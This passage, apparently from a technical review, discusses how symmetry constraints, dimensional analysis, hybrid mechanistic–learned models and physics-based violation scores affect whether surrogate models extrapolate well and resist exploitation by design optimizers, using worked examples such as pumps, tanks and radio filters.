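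Imposing the wrong symmetry can do harm even if no data point contradicts it. In another sorting task, the left and right sides of the workspace had different shades of grey, so the mirror image of a scene never occurred. The symmetric network succeeded 71.5% of the time and the ordinary one 99.5%, because the symmetric network could tell left from right only by learning the shades. In a design search, an invariant surrogate would predict the same value for a design and its mirror image, even if only one had been measured. This extends the data without new measurements if the symmetry is right, but if it is wrong, the training data won't show the error.

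### Approximate symmetry

Training could instead encourage the symmetry without enforcing it, by adding a penalty μ·((h₁ − h₂)/2)² on the difference between the two predictions for the mirror-image pair. With noise-free data on both designs, the predictions become 0.8 ± 0.2/(1 + μ). For μ = 1 they are 0.9 and 0.7, with a mean squared error of 0.01. The better design ranks first for any finite μ. If only one design has been measured, the penalty makes the model predict the same value for the other, as an exact symmetry would.

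The drawback is that when the symmetry does hold, noise makes the two predictions differ slightly, and the optimizer picks the one that is too high. An exact constraint prevents this error.

Data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on randomly transformed copies of each example, also produces approximate symmetry. PET and ORB learn rotational symmetry this way. Bigi and colleagues report that the remaining errors are negligible or easy to control, since they can be measured by rotating a structure and comparing the predictions. Augmentation does not protect against a wrong symmetry, because training on mirrored copies that keep the original value would teach the network to predict 0.8 for both designs.

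Energy conservation is harder to learn approximately because it does not correspond to any transformation of the atoms' positions. Training can penalize non-conservative forces, but computing the penalty exactly can take three model evaluations per atom, or 576 for the 192-atom water sample.

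## Dimensional analysis

Every physical relationship holds regardless of the units of measurement. A pump uses the same power whether an engineer measures its diameter in metres or inches. Dimensional analysis builds this symmetry into a model as a hard constraint.

### The pi theorem and the power of a pump

The dimensions of N physical variables form a matrix A, in which each column lists one variable's powers of mass, length, time and so on. By the Buckingham pi theorem, one can rewrite a physical relationship among these variables using only N − rank(A) dimensionless groups, which are products of powers of the variables in which all units cancel. The exponents γ of each group satisfy Aγ = 0.

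For pumps of the same shape, the power P depends on the density ρ and viscosity μ of the liquid, the speed n in revolutions per second, and the diameter D. (The flow rate would add another group, so assume that it stays proportional to nD³.) The matrix is

| | P | ρ | n | D | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Length | 2 | −3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Time | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

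Its rank is 3, so the five variables form two groups. To find the first, cancel the dimensions of P one at a time:

- Dividing by ρ removes mass and leaves length⁵/time³.
- Dividing by n³ removes time and leaves length⁵.
- Dividing by D⁵ leaves a pure number.

The same steps turn the viscosity into μ/(ρnD²), whose inverse is called the Reynolds number, Re. The relationship is therefore

P = ρn³D⁵ · φ(Re), with Re = ρnD²/μ

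The engineer has to learn the function φ from data because the theorem does not determine it, but φ has one input instead of four. Testing every combination of ten values of each raw variable would take 10,000 experiments, while testing ten values of Re takes ten.

### Designs inside and outside the data

At a fixed value of φ, doubling the diameter multiplies the power by 2⁵, or 32. Doubling the diameter and running the pump at a quarter of the speed leaves Re unchanged, so the power halves, whatever φ is. A surrogate with the wrong φ therefore still ranks pumps with the same Re correctly by power, as long as its φ is positive.

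Suppose the engineer has tested pumps in water with diameters of 0.1 to 0.2 m at 20 to 50 revolutions per second. These tests cover Reynolds numbers from about 200,000 to 2 million. To predict the performance of a 0.4 m pump at 10 revolutions per second, a black-box model of the raw variables would have to extrapolate in both diameter and speed. But the pump's Reynolds number is 1.6 million, so the dimensionless surrogate would interpolate.

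Dimensional analysis no longer protects the surrogate when the optimizer doubles the diameter at a fixed speed, which quadruples Re. A 0.4 m pump at 50 revolutions per second has a Reynolds number of 8 million, four times the highest value in the data, so φ is again a black box extrapolating beyond its data. The factor ρn³D⁵ also magnifies errors in φ. An error of 0.01 changes the predicted power by 0.4 kW for the largest and fastest tested pump, but by 12.8 kW for this one.

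Outside the sampled interval, the predicted φ depends on the functions used to fit it. In *Dimensionally consistent surrogate modelling through dimensional analysis and harmonic expansions*, Tarrus and Gisbert (2026) build surrogates of this form from sines and cosines whose period is the length of the sampled interval. Fitted to the pump data, such a surrogate would predict the same φ at a Reynolds number of 8 million as at 800,000. They say that their fit to a non-periodic quantity is meant only for the sampled interval, but an optimizer would need an explicit limit to stay there.

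### Tests outside the training ranges

*Dimensionless machine learning* (Villar, Yao and colleagues, 2022) turns this reduction into a general method. An algorithm finds the dimensionless groups, any ordinary regressor learns from them, and a final step multiplies the regressor's output by a product of the inputs that has the right units. The resulting model respects units exactly, as long as the user lists the units of every input.

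They tested the recipe on two masses hanging one below the other on springs. Two Hamiltonian neural networks learned to predict the motion from 30,000 training examples. The networks had the same number of parameters and the same training settings, but one used raw inputs and the other dimensionless ones. The table shows the average relative error in position and momentum.

| Test data | Raw inputs | Dimensionless inputs |
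|---|---|---|
| Same ranges as in training | 0.0055 | 0.0061 |
| All quantities involving kilograms multiplied by 3 to 7 | 0.3669 | 0.0089 |
| Masses, spring constants and lengths from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 2 | 0.1885 | 0.0435 |

The second row tests only a change of units, so the second network's low error there does not show that it can extrapolate. Each test example had its own factor, which cancels in every dimensionless group, so the network received exactly the same inputs as in the first row. Villar and colleagues attribute its slightly higher error in the second row to the error measure, which is not itself dimensionless.

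The third row shows a harder test. In training, one mass was at most twice the other, but here it could be up to five times as large, so some of the dimensionless inputs were also new. The dimensionless network's error was seven times its error on familiar data, but still less than a quarter of the other network's.

Rodríguez-Arelis and Welch (2023), in *Data-Adaptive Dimensional Analysis for Accurate Interpolation and Extrapolation in Computer Experiments*, found that the benefit depends heavily on which groups the engineer chooses. Any product of dimensionless groups is also dimensionless, so the theorem allows infinitely many choices. They fitted Gaussian processes to a formula for the temperature inside a hot sphere as it cools in a fluid, and then tested them on larger spheres, later times, warmer fluids and smaller initial temperature differences. With 560 training runs, the error was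 about 18% with raw variables, 2% with well-chosen groups and 56% with groups from an earlier study. (An error of 100% is no better than always predicting the average.)

The last choice probably did so badly because every test point was an extrapolation, even in dimensionless terms. One of its inputs, the fluid's temperature divided by the initial temperature difference, was between 3 and 5.4 in training and between 5.4 and 7 in the test. Its output was the sphere's temperature divided by the same difference, which rises one for one with that input according to the formula. The better choice subtracts the fluid's temperature from the sphere's before dividing, which makes the output independent of that input. This subtraction comes from knowing how objects cool, not just from the units, so dimensional analysis is only part of the reason for the 2%.

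In a simpler test, on a falling object, predictions made with well-chosen dimensionless groups were more accurate outside the raw training ranges than inside them. The new ranges had longer times and stronger gravity, but their dimensionless inputs all lay within the training range, probably in a part that the data covered densely. Another valid choice of groups had little or no predictive power, inside or outside the raw ranges.

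### Learning the groups from data

If the choice of groups matters so much, one could learn the groups from data. *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi* (Bakarji, Callaham et al., 2022) presents three ways to do this. One is a neural network whose first layer takes logarithms of the inputs, forms weighted sums and exponentiates them, so each result is a product of powers of the inputs, with the weights as exponents. A penalty on ‖Aγ‖² pushes the exponents towards dimensionless combinations but doesn't enforce them exactly.

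For a bead sliding on a rotating hoop, the network recovered the two groups known from theory, except that the exponent of the rotation speed was 1.990 instead of 2. This error hardly matters near the data, but over a tenfold change in speed it shifts the group containing that speed by about 2%.

Another method from Bakarji and colleagues considers only exactly dimensionless groups and looks for a short differential equation with these groups as coefficients. For the hoop, the best equation closely followed the true motion at parameter values outside the training range, while a simpler one followed it only roughly. For a fluid heated from below, an equation fitted to five simulations near the onset of convection also matched three withheld simulations farther from it. Bakarji and colleagues don't report how accurate the same methods are without the constraint, so these results don't show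 how much of the accuracy comes from respecting units.

Xie, Liu and Gan (2021), in *Data-driven discovery of dimensionless numbers and scaling laws from experimental measurements*, used data from real experiments. When a powerful laser melts metal, some of the metal vaporizes and leaves a narrow cavity called a keyhole. From 91 measurements on three alloys, they found a single dimensionless group that predicts the ratio of the keyhole's depth to the beam's radius with an R² of 0.98. Physicists had already derived the same group from the theory of heat transfer. In 93 metal parts made by 3D printing, the usual measure of laser energy per volume, which has units, explained porosity poorly (R² of 0.13), while pairs of dimensionless groups explained it with an R² of up to 0.95.

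Xie and colleagues expect such groups to make manufacturing processes easier to optimize, but neither they nor the other researchers ran an optimizer on their surrogates and verified the designs it chose. The argument that dimensional analysis protects against exploitation therefore relies on extrapolation tests, which are weaker evidence than verifying an optimizer's chosen designs.

### When a variable is missing

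Engineers have long used dimensional analysis to predict how ships and aircraft will behave from tests on small models. The prediction is valid if every relevant dimensionless group has the same value at both scales. If the analysis omits a relevant variable, it also omits at least one group, and a law that fits at one scale can then fail at another, which is called a scale effect.

Villar and colleagues discuss a famous example from physics in which the scale is a wavelength. The task is to predict how brightly a hot, perfectly black body glows at each wavelength λ and temperature T. A physicist in the 1890s would also have listed the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k, which relates temperature to energy. These four quantities form no dimensionless group, and only one product of them has the units of the brightness B. The only possible law is therefore

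B = C · ckT/λ⁴

where C is a number to be fitted. With C = 2, this law fits perfectly at long wavelengths but fails badly at short ones. The missing variable is Planck's constant h, and the correct law is

B = (2hc²/λ⁵) / (exp(hc/λkT) − 1)

For a body at 5,800 K, roughly the temperature of the Sun's surface, the first law is only 5% too high at a wavelength of 25 micrometres. At 0.5 micrometres, where the body is brightest, the prediction is 29 times the true value. The predicted brightness keeps rising as the wavelength shrinks, so an optimizer looking for the brightest wavelength would choose the shortest one allowed. If that were 0.1 micrometres, the true brightness there would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the peak.

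A black-box model of brightness as a function of wavelength and temperature would not have this problem within its data, because h never changes and so is not needed as an input. Tarrus and Gisbert assume that the effect of any unlisted quantity is either negligible or roughly constant over the data, but being constant is not enough for a model that respects units. A constant with units can determine which formulas are possible, so leaving it out can make the constrained model worse than an unconstrained one even on the training data.

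A poor fit is a sign that a variable may be missing from the list. When Xie and colleagues omitted the metal's thermal diffusivity (how fast heat spreads through it) from the list for the keyhole data, the best achievable R² fell from 0.98 to below 0.80. Without the diffusivity, the units allow the laser power and the beam radius r to enter a dimensionless group only as power divided by r², so halving the radius must have the same effect as quadrupling the power. In the correct group, power is divided by r^1.5, so halving the radius is equivalent to multiplying the power by only about 2.8. An optimizer using the incomplete list would probably overrate narrow beams.

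The warning appears only if the data include conditions where the missing variable matters. Measurements of a hot body taken only at long wavelengths would fit the wrong law almost perfectly. Villar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot discover missing constants. Rodríguez-Arelis and Welch point out that surrogates for simulations have an advantage because the code contains the complete list of variables, although some may be hidden in files that describe a particular setting.

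A missing variable can also make an extrapolation look like an interpolation. The list of variables for the pump left out the pressure margin, which is how far the inlet pressure exceeds the pressure at which the water starts to vaporize. Dividing this margin by ρn²D² gives another dimensionless group, and a low value means a risk of cavitation. With a margin of 100 kilopascals, the group was never below 1 in the tested pumps. At the same margin, a 0.1 m pump running at 150 revolutions per second has a value of only 0.44, but its Reynolds number of 1.5 million is well within the data. This pump would look like a safe interpolation, although the measurements don't cover whether it cavitates.

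## Mechanistic models with learned parts

In the pump formula P = ρn³D⁵ · φ(Re), dimensional analysis fixes everything except the function φ, which the engineer learns from data. Most grey-box models also combine a fixed part with a learned part, but their fixed part is a set of mechanistic equations, such as mass and energy balances.

### Serial and parallel arrangements

*A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* (Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch, 2024) describes two basic arrangements. In a serial model, a learned part supplies an unknown quantity, such as a reaction rate, to the mechanistic equations. In a parallel model, the mechanistic equations make a complete prediction and a learned part corrects it. The review traces current work to Psichogios and Ungar, who showed in 1992 that building process knowledge into neural networks can improve extrapolation and reduce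 the data they need.

The two arrangements extrapolate differently, as an invented example shows. Liquid flows through a stirred tank of volume V at a rate of q cubic metres per hour, bringing in a reactant at a concentration of 2 kilomoles per cubic metre. In steady operation, the reactant either flows out again at the tank's own concentration c or reacts, so

q · (2 − c) = V · r(c)

The engineer does not know that the true reaction rate is r(c) = c, and learns r from data. All the data come from a 1 m³ tank with flows of 0.5 to 2 m³ per hour. The concentration in that tank ranges from 0.67 to 1.33, and the tank converts at most 1.33 kilomoles per hour.

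An optimizer now proposes a 10 m³ tank with a flow of 10. The volume, flow and output are all far outside the data, but the concentration would be 1.0, which the data cover. The serial model needs the learned rate only at that concentration, so it correctly predicts an output of 10 kilomoles per hour. If the flow were 1 instead, the concentration would fall to 0.18, and the model would have to extrapolate the learned rate.

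A parallel model might start from the mistaken rate r(c) = 0.8c and learn a correction to the output as a function of volume and flow. Within the data, the correction never exceeds 0.19 kilomoles per hour. The large tank requires a correction of 1.11, but the data don't determine what the learned part adds there. If it adds nothing, the model predicts 8.9 instead of the correct 10.

Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore expect a parallel correction to help mainly within the range of the training data. They mention an exception: the learned part may use separate measurements, such as spectra, that stay in their usual range while the mechanistic part extrapolates. A serial model also fails when the assumed mechanism stops governing the process. For example, if the large tank mixed poorly, no single concentration would describe it.

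Sensors usually record concentrations and temperatures, not reaction rates, so the engineer has to infer the data for the learned part. Caspari, Bierweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Hybrid Modeling*, do this in stages. They first look for the values p₁, p₂, … of the unknown quantity over time with which the balance equations best reproduce the measurements. A penalty on the squared jumps,

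Σₖ w · (pₖ₊₁ − pₖ)²

keeps these values from changing abruptly without a physical reason. They then train an ordinary machine-learning model to predict p from the variables that correlate with it. If no values of p reproduce the measurements well, the error must lie in the mechanistic part, and the engineer finds out before training anything.

Caspari and colleagues prefer few inputs because this reduces the risk of extrapolation. However, choosing inputs by correlation leaves out of the learned part any variable that stayed constant in the data, because such a variable cannot correlate with anything. The optimizer can then change that variable as if it had no effect on p.

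### Schuppert's result

A grey-box model of a whole plant may contain several learned parts, connected by a flowsheet that specifies which unit feeds which. Schuppert reports in *Structured hybrid modelling* that the model's ability to extrapolate depends only on the complexity of the individual learned parts, even if the flowsheet as a whole is complex.

Suppose that a yield depends on four inputs and the engineer wants to cover ten levels of each. As with the pump's four raw variables, a single black box needs data on 10,000 combinations. If the process has two stages with two inputs each, and the overall yield is the product of the stage yields, the model is

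y = f₁(x₁, x₂) · f₂(x₃, x₄)

Each box now needs 100 combinations, which makes 200 in total. This works even if the engineer can measure only the overall yield y. One series of experiments varies x₁ and x₂ while the other two inputs stay at reference values a₃ and a₄. Another varies x₃ and x₄ while x₁ and x₂ stay at a₁ and a₂. Any other combination then follows from

y(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = y(x₁, x₂, a₃, a₄) · y(a₁, a₂, x₃, x₄) / y(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄)

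provided that the yield at the reference point is not zero. The two series share that point, so 199 different experiments determine the remaining 9,801 yields.

This helps against exploitation because an optimizer can pick an untried combination without taking either box outside its training data. If each box overestimates its stage by at most 5%, the model overestimates the whole process by at most 10.25%. A single black box trained on the same 199 experiments has no such limit on its error at the other 9,801 combinations.

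Schuppert attaches three conditions to the result:

- The flowsheet has to match the structure of the real process.
- The structure has to reduce the number of dimensions that the data must cover. Equations wrapped around one box with four inputs would not achieve this.
- The engineer has to be able to determine the learned parts from measurements of the overall process.

An error in the flowsheet may not show up in the data. If a by-product of the first stage disturbs the second, the true yield might be lower by k · (x₁ − a₁)(x₃ − a₃). This loss is zero in all 199 experiments, since each holds either x₁ or x₃ at its reference value. The model fits the data perfectly but overestimates the yield of every design that raises both inputs. A few extra experiments that change all four inputs together would expose the error.

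Ordinary operating data can violate the last condition. If operators always raise x₁ and x₃ together, the recordings cannot separate the effects of the two stages. The controllers in the Swiss apartment caused the same problem by always heating in response to the weather.

### Keeping the search inside the validity domain

The equations can hold far outside the data, where the learned part often fails. In 2007, Kahrs and Marquardt used the validity domain of a grey-box model as a constraint in process optimization. In a serial model, this constraint only needs to cover the inputs of the learned part. For the tank, it requires a concentration between 0.67 and 1.33, which allows any volume V as long as the flow is between V/2 and 2V per hour. The optimizer could therefore choose a 10 m³ tank with a flow of 10 m³ per hour, whereas an equally cautious constraint on a black-box model of volume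 and flow would allow only 1 m³ tanks. Such a constraint restricts the optimizer less with a serial model than with the quadratic pump model, which had to stay below the highest measured speed.

The simplest domain is a box, with separate lower and upper limits for each input. If pressure always rose with temperature in the data, the box would still include high pressure with low temperature, which never occurred. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the data, excludes such corners but still includes holes and curved gaps in the data. A one-class support vector machine can follow the shape of the data more closely. It places a smooth bump on selected data points, adds up the bumps with fitted weights, and counts an input as valid if the sum exceeds a threshold.

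Instead of forbidding the region outside the domain, a controller can switch the learned part off there. Elsheikh, Ortmanns and colleagues (2023), in *Control of an Industrial Distillation Column Using a Hybrid Model*, do this for a column that separates a solvent from waste liquids. Their prediction is

ỹ = y + g · e

where y comes from simplified mass balances and e is a neural network's estimate of their error. The weight g is close to 1 inside the domain and falls smoothly towards 0 outside it. The controller also keeps e between the smallest and largest errors in the training data, so the optimizer cannot benefit from an absurdly large correction.

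They tested the controller on a detailed simulator of the column. While the process stayed inside the domain, the controller with the weighted correction reached the target purity in less than half an hour, compared with 1.2 hours for one that used only the simplified equations. After the feed dropped by about 40%, the process left the domain and the weight fell nearly to zero. Both controllers now behaved alike and needed around three hours. A controller that always used the full correction was much faster, so the network was still useful where the method had switched it off. (Control improved when the method extended the domain after checking predictions against new measurements.)

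This result illustrates the downside of caution, but it does not show that the full correction is safe. A validity domain marks where there are data, which may not match where the learned part is accurate. The controller also took new measurements at every step, which an engineer who designs a plant once and then builds it cannot do.

Worst-case checks address a different danger, which is that a design works under expected conditions but fails under others. Wang, Wilhelm and Stuber (2022), in *Semi-Infinite Optimization with Hybrid Models*, examine a wastewater reactor in which bacteria convert ammonium. A small neural network supplies the reaction rate to the mass balances. The reactor has to keep ammonium below 30 milligrams per litre and dissolved oxygen below 2, even if the ammonium in the inflow rises from 31 to as much as 40. The method looks for the air flow Q whose worst violation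 is smallest:

min over Q of max over inflow of max(ammonium − 30, oxygen − 2)

An ordinary optimizer might stop at a local optimum and miss the worst inflow. Wang and colleagues use global optimization, which also computes bounds that prove, within a small tolerance, that no better or worse case exists. The answer is 0.288, which is positive, so every air flow violates a limit for some inflow. Adjusting the air flow in response to the inflow would not help, because a second calculation that allows for this gives the same value.

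Although the proof covers every inflow in the range, it treats the model's learned reaction rate as exact, so an optimizer could still exploit an error in that rate. To guard against this, the engineer would have to treat the rate as uncertain too, which requires a trustworthy bound on its error.

### Wave forces on a tower

A study of wave forces on an offshore tower measured how the benefit of physics changes as the data run out. Morison's equation, a standard engineering formula, calculates the force from the water's velocity U and acceleration U̇:

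F = C_d · U|U| + C_m · U̇

The coefficients C_d and C_m depend on the structure. *Grey-box Models for wave loading prediction* (Pitchforth, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) combines this formula with a Gaussian process in two ways. The parallel model adds a learned correction to Morison's prediction, and the other model feeds that prediction into the Gaussian process as an extra input. The table gives squared errors as a percentage of the variance of the measured force, so 100% is no better than always predicting the mean. Coverage is the share of the test conditions' area in the velocity-acceleration plane that the training and validation data both enclose.

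| Model | All the data | No coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Morison's equation, fitted | 19.5% | – |
| Gaussian process alone | 14.6% | 100% |
| Morison's prediction as an extra input | 14.1% | 100% |
| Parallel, handbook coefficients | – | 54% |
| Parallel, coefficients fitted beforehand | 13.8% | 21% |

(With all the data, the parallel model used coefficients fitted to the training set.)

With plenty of data, the physics reduced the error by less than one percentage point compared with the Gaussian process alone. When the data lacked coverage, the physics made a large difference, but only in the parallel model. The Gaussian process has a prior mean of zero here. Far from the data, the parallel model therefore predicts the force given by Morison's equation, while the model with the extra input predicts zero force regardless of that equation.

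The parallel model therefore does at least as well here as its mechanistic part alone, but the learned correction contributes nothing where there are no data nearby. A neural network's correction would not automatically return to zero there, so a parallel model that uses one needs something like the weight that Elsheikh and colleagues use. The 21% is also slightly optimistic, because Pitchforth and colleagues had fitted those coefficients to the full validation set, which the Gaussian process did not have at zero coverage.

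### Seven batches of citric acid

More flexible learned parts did worse on a pilot-scale crystallizer, which boils water off a citric acid solution until crystals form. Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues (2026) used data from seven batches in *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes*. The mechanistic model calculates evaporation from the difference between the water's vapour pressure and the vessel pressure, and heating from the temperature difference between the steam and the liquid.

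The researchers compared several ways of adding learned parts. One multiplies the evaporation and heating terms by correction factors. Another keeps the form of these terms but replaces the known laws for vapour pressure and steam temperature inside them with polynomials. The most flexible models replace whole terms with a neural network. For each test, they held out one complete batch and used only the other six to choose the network's size and settings. The table gives the average error in hundredths, with the standard deviation across tests.

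| Model | Training error | Error on held-out batches |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic, constants for pure water | 2.77 | 3.32 ± 1.01 |
| Mechanistic, published constants for citric acid | 4.82 | 3.42 ± 1.09 |
| Linear correction factors | 1.85 | 1.88 ± 0.61 |
| Neural-network correction factors | 1.79 | 2.27 ± 1.96 |
| Neural network for whole terms | 1.20 | 2.91 ± 2.77 |
| Polynomials in place of known laws | 2.33 | 13.4 ± 2.49 |

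The model with the lowest training error ranked only fourth from the bottom, behind both kinds of correction factor, so training error was a poor guide to performance on a new batch. The order of the neural-network models is uncertain because there were only seven batches and the standard deviations were large, but the polynomials were clearly worse than the mechanistic model with no learned part.

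The polynomials supplied quantities to mechanistic equations, so this is an important exception to the idea that serial models extrapolate well. Villumsen and colleagues explain that the equations can amplify small errors in a learned quantity. For example, if the water's vapour pressure is 0.16 bar and the vessel's pressure is 0.15 bar, evaporation depends on the difference of 0.01 bar. Overestimating the vapour pressure by 5%, or 0.008 bar, then raises the predicted evaporation by 80%. A version that kept the mechanistic evaporation term and learned only the heating did about as well as the neural-network corrections, so where the learned part enters the equations matters as much as how many inputs it has.

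Learning only slightly improved predictions of when crystals would form. The typical error fell from 8.6 minutes with the mechanistic model to 6.7 with linear corrections. Neither this study nor the one on waves ran an optimizer on its models, so both measure extrapolation rather than exploitation.

### Optimizing a reactor with a learned discrepancy

Jones, Eugene and Dowling, in *Decision Making with Hybrid Models Under Parameter and Epistemic Uncertainty*, optimized on a parallel model. In their simulated reactor, substance A turns into B and can turn back, while B turns into a waste product C at a rate proportional to the cube of B's concentration. The mechanistic model leaves out the reverse reaction and makes the rate of waste formation proportional to B's concentration. A Gaussian process learns the discrepancy in B from noisy simulated data.

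The correction reduced the mean squared error from 0.45–2.35, depending on temperature, to 0.10–0.31. The researchers then searched for the reaction time and temperature that maximize the concentration of B minus half the concentrations of A and C. The true optimum lies at a low temperature and a long time. The simplified model also placed the optimum at a low temperature, but its reaction time was too short and it underestimated the achievable value. With the correction, the predicted optimum was close to the true one.

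This is evidence that a learned discrepancy can improve a decision, but it is only a weak test of resistance to exploitation. The search covered much the same times and temperatures as the data, where even a black-box model might do well. The paper claims that the grey-box model needs less data than pure machine learning, but leaves a comparison with a standalone Gaussian process for future work. It also shows the optima on contour plots without reporting the regret. The simplified model underestimated performance, so the correction mainly helped the optimizer find better conditions it would have missed, rather than keeping it from choosing conditions that would do worse than predicted.

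### How a learned part can override the theory

In both parallel studies, the researchers fitted the mechanistic model first and then trained the correction on the remaining error. If both parts are trained at once, a flexible correction can make the mechanistic part irrelevant. Takeishi and Kalousis (2022) prove this in *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models* for models whose neural network can represent any continuous function with or without the mechanistic part. For any two settings of the mechanistic parameters, the network can adapt so that the training errors are practically equal, so the data cannot determine which setting is right.

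The pump without cavitation shows why this matters to an optimizer. The model adds a flexible correction to the theory 12v − bv³, where the true value of b is 1. The correction is always zero at v = 0. The table shows the correction needed to fit the measurements at v = 0.5 and v = 1, and the model's prediction at v = 2 if the correction has faded to zero there.

| b | Correction at v = 0.5 | Correction at v = 1 | Sum of squares | Prediction at v = 2 |
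|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.125 | −1 | 1.02 | 24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 1 | 1.02 | 8 |

All three models fit perfectly. But with b = 0, the theory loses its cubic term, and an optimizer would again choose the highest speed allowed. Fading out the correction does not prevent this, because the error is in the theory, which remains.

The usual remedy is to minimize the prediction error plus λ times a regularizer, a term that encodes a preference for how to divide the prediction between the theory and the learned correction. A common choice is the sum of squares of the correction, which favors using the theory for as much of the prediction as possible. This selects b = 1 in the pump example, but the theory there is complete. When the theory is incomplete, the true parameters may not give the smallest correction. Takeishi and Kalousis simulated two substances that react while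 spreading through space, with a theory that covered only the spreading. The sum-of-squares regularizer was not smallest at the true spreading rates. Multiplying it by a measure of the correlation between theory and correction produced several minima, one of them close to the true rates.

They do not recommend that product in general, since nobody knows the true parameters in a real application. Instead, they propose examining how a regularizer behaves before relying on it. They give the network the theory's parameters as an extra input and train it on many random values. The trained model then works for any parameter values, so a researcher can plot the regularizer against the parameters without retraining. A flat plot indicates that the regularizer cannot determine a parameter. In measurements of algae and the small animals that eat them, the plot was nearly flat for the algae's growth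 rate.

A serial model avoids the most direct form of the problem. Takeishi and Kalousis point out that a learned part cannot bypass the theory when the theory produces the final output. The tank's mass balance holds whatever rate the network supplies. But if the tank's effective volume is also unknown, the data determine only the product V · r(c), so the network can compensate for a wrong volume with a wrong rate.

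Fitting the theory first, as in the wave and reactor studies, also keeps the learned part from fitting what the theory could explain, but it does not guarantee the right parameters. It selects the parameters that minimize the theory's own squared error. When the combined model fits the data exactly, the correction equals the theory's residual, so the sum-of-squares regularizer selects the same parameters. In another example by Takeishi and Kalousis, the data follow sin x + cos x and the theory is a · sin(x + c). Since √2 · sin(x + π/4) equals sin x + cos x, the theory can fit the data with no correction. If the cosine came from a separate effect that the theory omits, the parameters would be wrong despite the perfect fit.

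## Using physical laws to detect false optima

An engineer can also train a black-box surrogate and use physics only to check its predictions. A prediction that violates a known law must be wrong somewhere, and the engineer can measure the violation without running another simulation. Physics-informed training penalizes the same violation while the surrogate is being fitted, whereas this method uses it afterward as a warning.

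### A violation score for radio filters

*Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (Xue, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on frequency-selective surfaces, which are sheets of repeated metal patterns that let some radio frequencies through and reflect others. Each pattern is a 5.4 mm square of 18 × 18 pixels, which are either metal or empty. The patterns had to be symmetric, which leaves 45 free pixels and about 35 trillion possible designs.

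An electromagnetic solver takes one to ten minutes per design, so simulating 10,000 random designs took about two months. The team used 8,000 of them to train a neural network, 1,000 to choose its settings and 1,000 to test it. The network predicts the transmission T and the reflection R at frequencies from 20 to 30 GHz. These are complex numbers that give the strength and phase of the transmitted and reflected waves relative to the incoming wave.

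In front of the surface, the electric field is the sum of the incoming wave, which counts as 1, and the reflected wave R. Behind the surface it is T. The field along the surface must be continuous across it, which gives two conditions:

1 + Re(R) = Re(T) and Im(R) = Im(T)

The violation score adds up the amounts by which a prediction misses them:

V = |Re(T) − Re(R) − 1| + |Im(T) − Im(R)|

Suppose a design really has T = 0.5 + 0.5i and R = −0.5 + 0.5i. If the network predicts R correctly but gives T = 0.1 + 0.3i, the score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

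For comparison, Xue and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks from different random starting weights and measured how much their predictions disagreed. On the 1,000 test designs, the rank correlation between the physics score and the true error was 0.74 to 0.75 for the real parts of T and R, and 0.53 to 0.57 for the imaginary parts. The ensemble's disagreement correlated with the true error about as well, at 0.54 to 0.75. The test designs were random, like the training data, so these figures don't measure how well either score works on designs picked by an optimizer.

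### Searching for a filter

The researchers then searched for a band-stop filter, which blocks a band of frequencies, and a band-pass filter, which transmits one. They ran particle swarm optimization for 30 rounds. This method moves a group of candidate designs ("particles") through the design space. In the standard version, each particle is drawn towards the best design it has found and the best that any particle has found. A run succeeded if its best verified design had a transmission within 0.1 of the target on average. The table gives the share of 100 runs that succeeded.

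| What guided the search | Band-stop | Band-pass | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, with a shared best design | 10% | 0% | 35 s |
| Surrogate, without a shared best design | 28% | 99% | 36 s |
| Physics score | 23% | 96% | 108 s |
| Ensemble score | 24% | 99% | 390 s |
| Physics score and verified designs | 45% | 100% | 158 s |
| Ensemble score and verified designs | 52% | 100% | 444 s |
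| Expensive solver for every candidate | 79% | 100% | 1,419 s |

The standard search exploited the surrogate. In most runs, the predicted distance from the target fell below 0.05, but the verified distance was much larger. Once a false optimum became the shared best design, the whole swarm moved toward it, and the search had no verification step that could have displaced it.

Removing the shared best design raised the band-pass success rate from 0% to 99% without any physics. Part of this gain probably comes from how the researchers counted successes. In each round they added the candidate with the best prediction to a shortlist, which they verified after the search. A swarm that doesn't gather around one design produces a more varied shortlist, which is likely to include a success because many random designs are already about 0.1 from the band-pass target. Most random designs are about 0.3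 from the band-stop target.

In the third row, the physics score replaced predicted performance as each particle's guide. According to the text, particles moved towards designs with a *high* violation to explore regions unlike the training data. But the printed algorithm selects the lowest score, so the direction is a little uncertain. The researchers still chose designs for verification by predicted performance. The results did not differ significantly from those of the search guided by the surrogate alone.

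The workflow in the fifth and sixth rows runs the compute-intensive solver during the search, on one candidate per round. For the first ten rounds, the particles follow the physics or ensemble score. After that, they are drawn toward the verified designs, most strongly toward those closest to the target. After two rounds without improvement, they follow the score again until the next improvement.

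### What the physics score contributed

For the band-stop filter, removing the shared best design raised the success rate by 18 percentage points. Following the physics score instead of the surrogate's prediction then lowered the rate by 5 points, which could be chance. Using verified designs to guide the search added 22 points. Xue and colleagues don't report a version of this last workflow that omits the uncertainty score or replaces it with random exploration, so it is unclear how much of the 22-point gain depends on the score.

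According to the paper's abstract, physics-informed uncertainty raised the success rate from less than 10% to over 50%. But the version with the physics score reached only 45%. The version with the ensemble passed 50%, although the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The clearer benefit of the physics score is speed, since it needs one network instead of ten and a run took 158 seconds instead of 444. Running the solver on every candidate took nine times as long as the physics version, not counting the two months of simulations used to build the surrogate.

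None of these searches used the score to discard suspicious designs, which would be the most direct way to detect false optima. Xue and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that came closer, because it used uncertainty to choose which test designs to simulate. Simulating the 10% with the highest uncertainty reduced the largest remaining error by 50% to 60%, while simulating a random 10% hardly reduced it. But no optimizer had chosen those test designs either.

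### How closely violations follow errors

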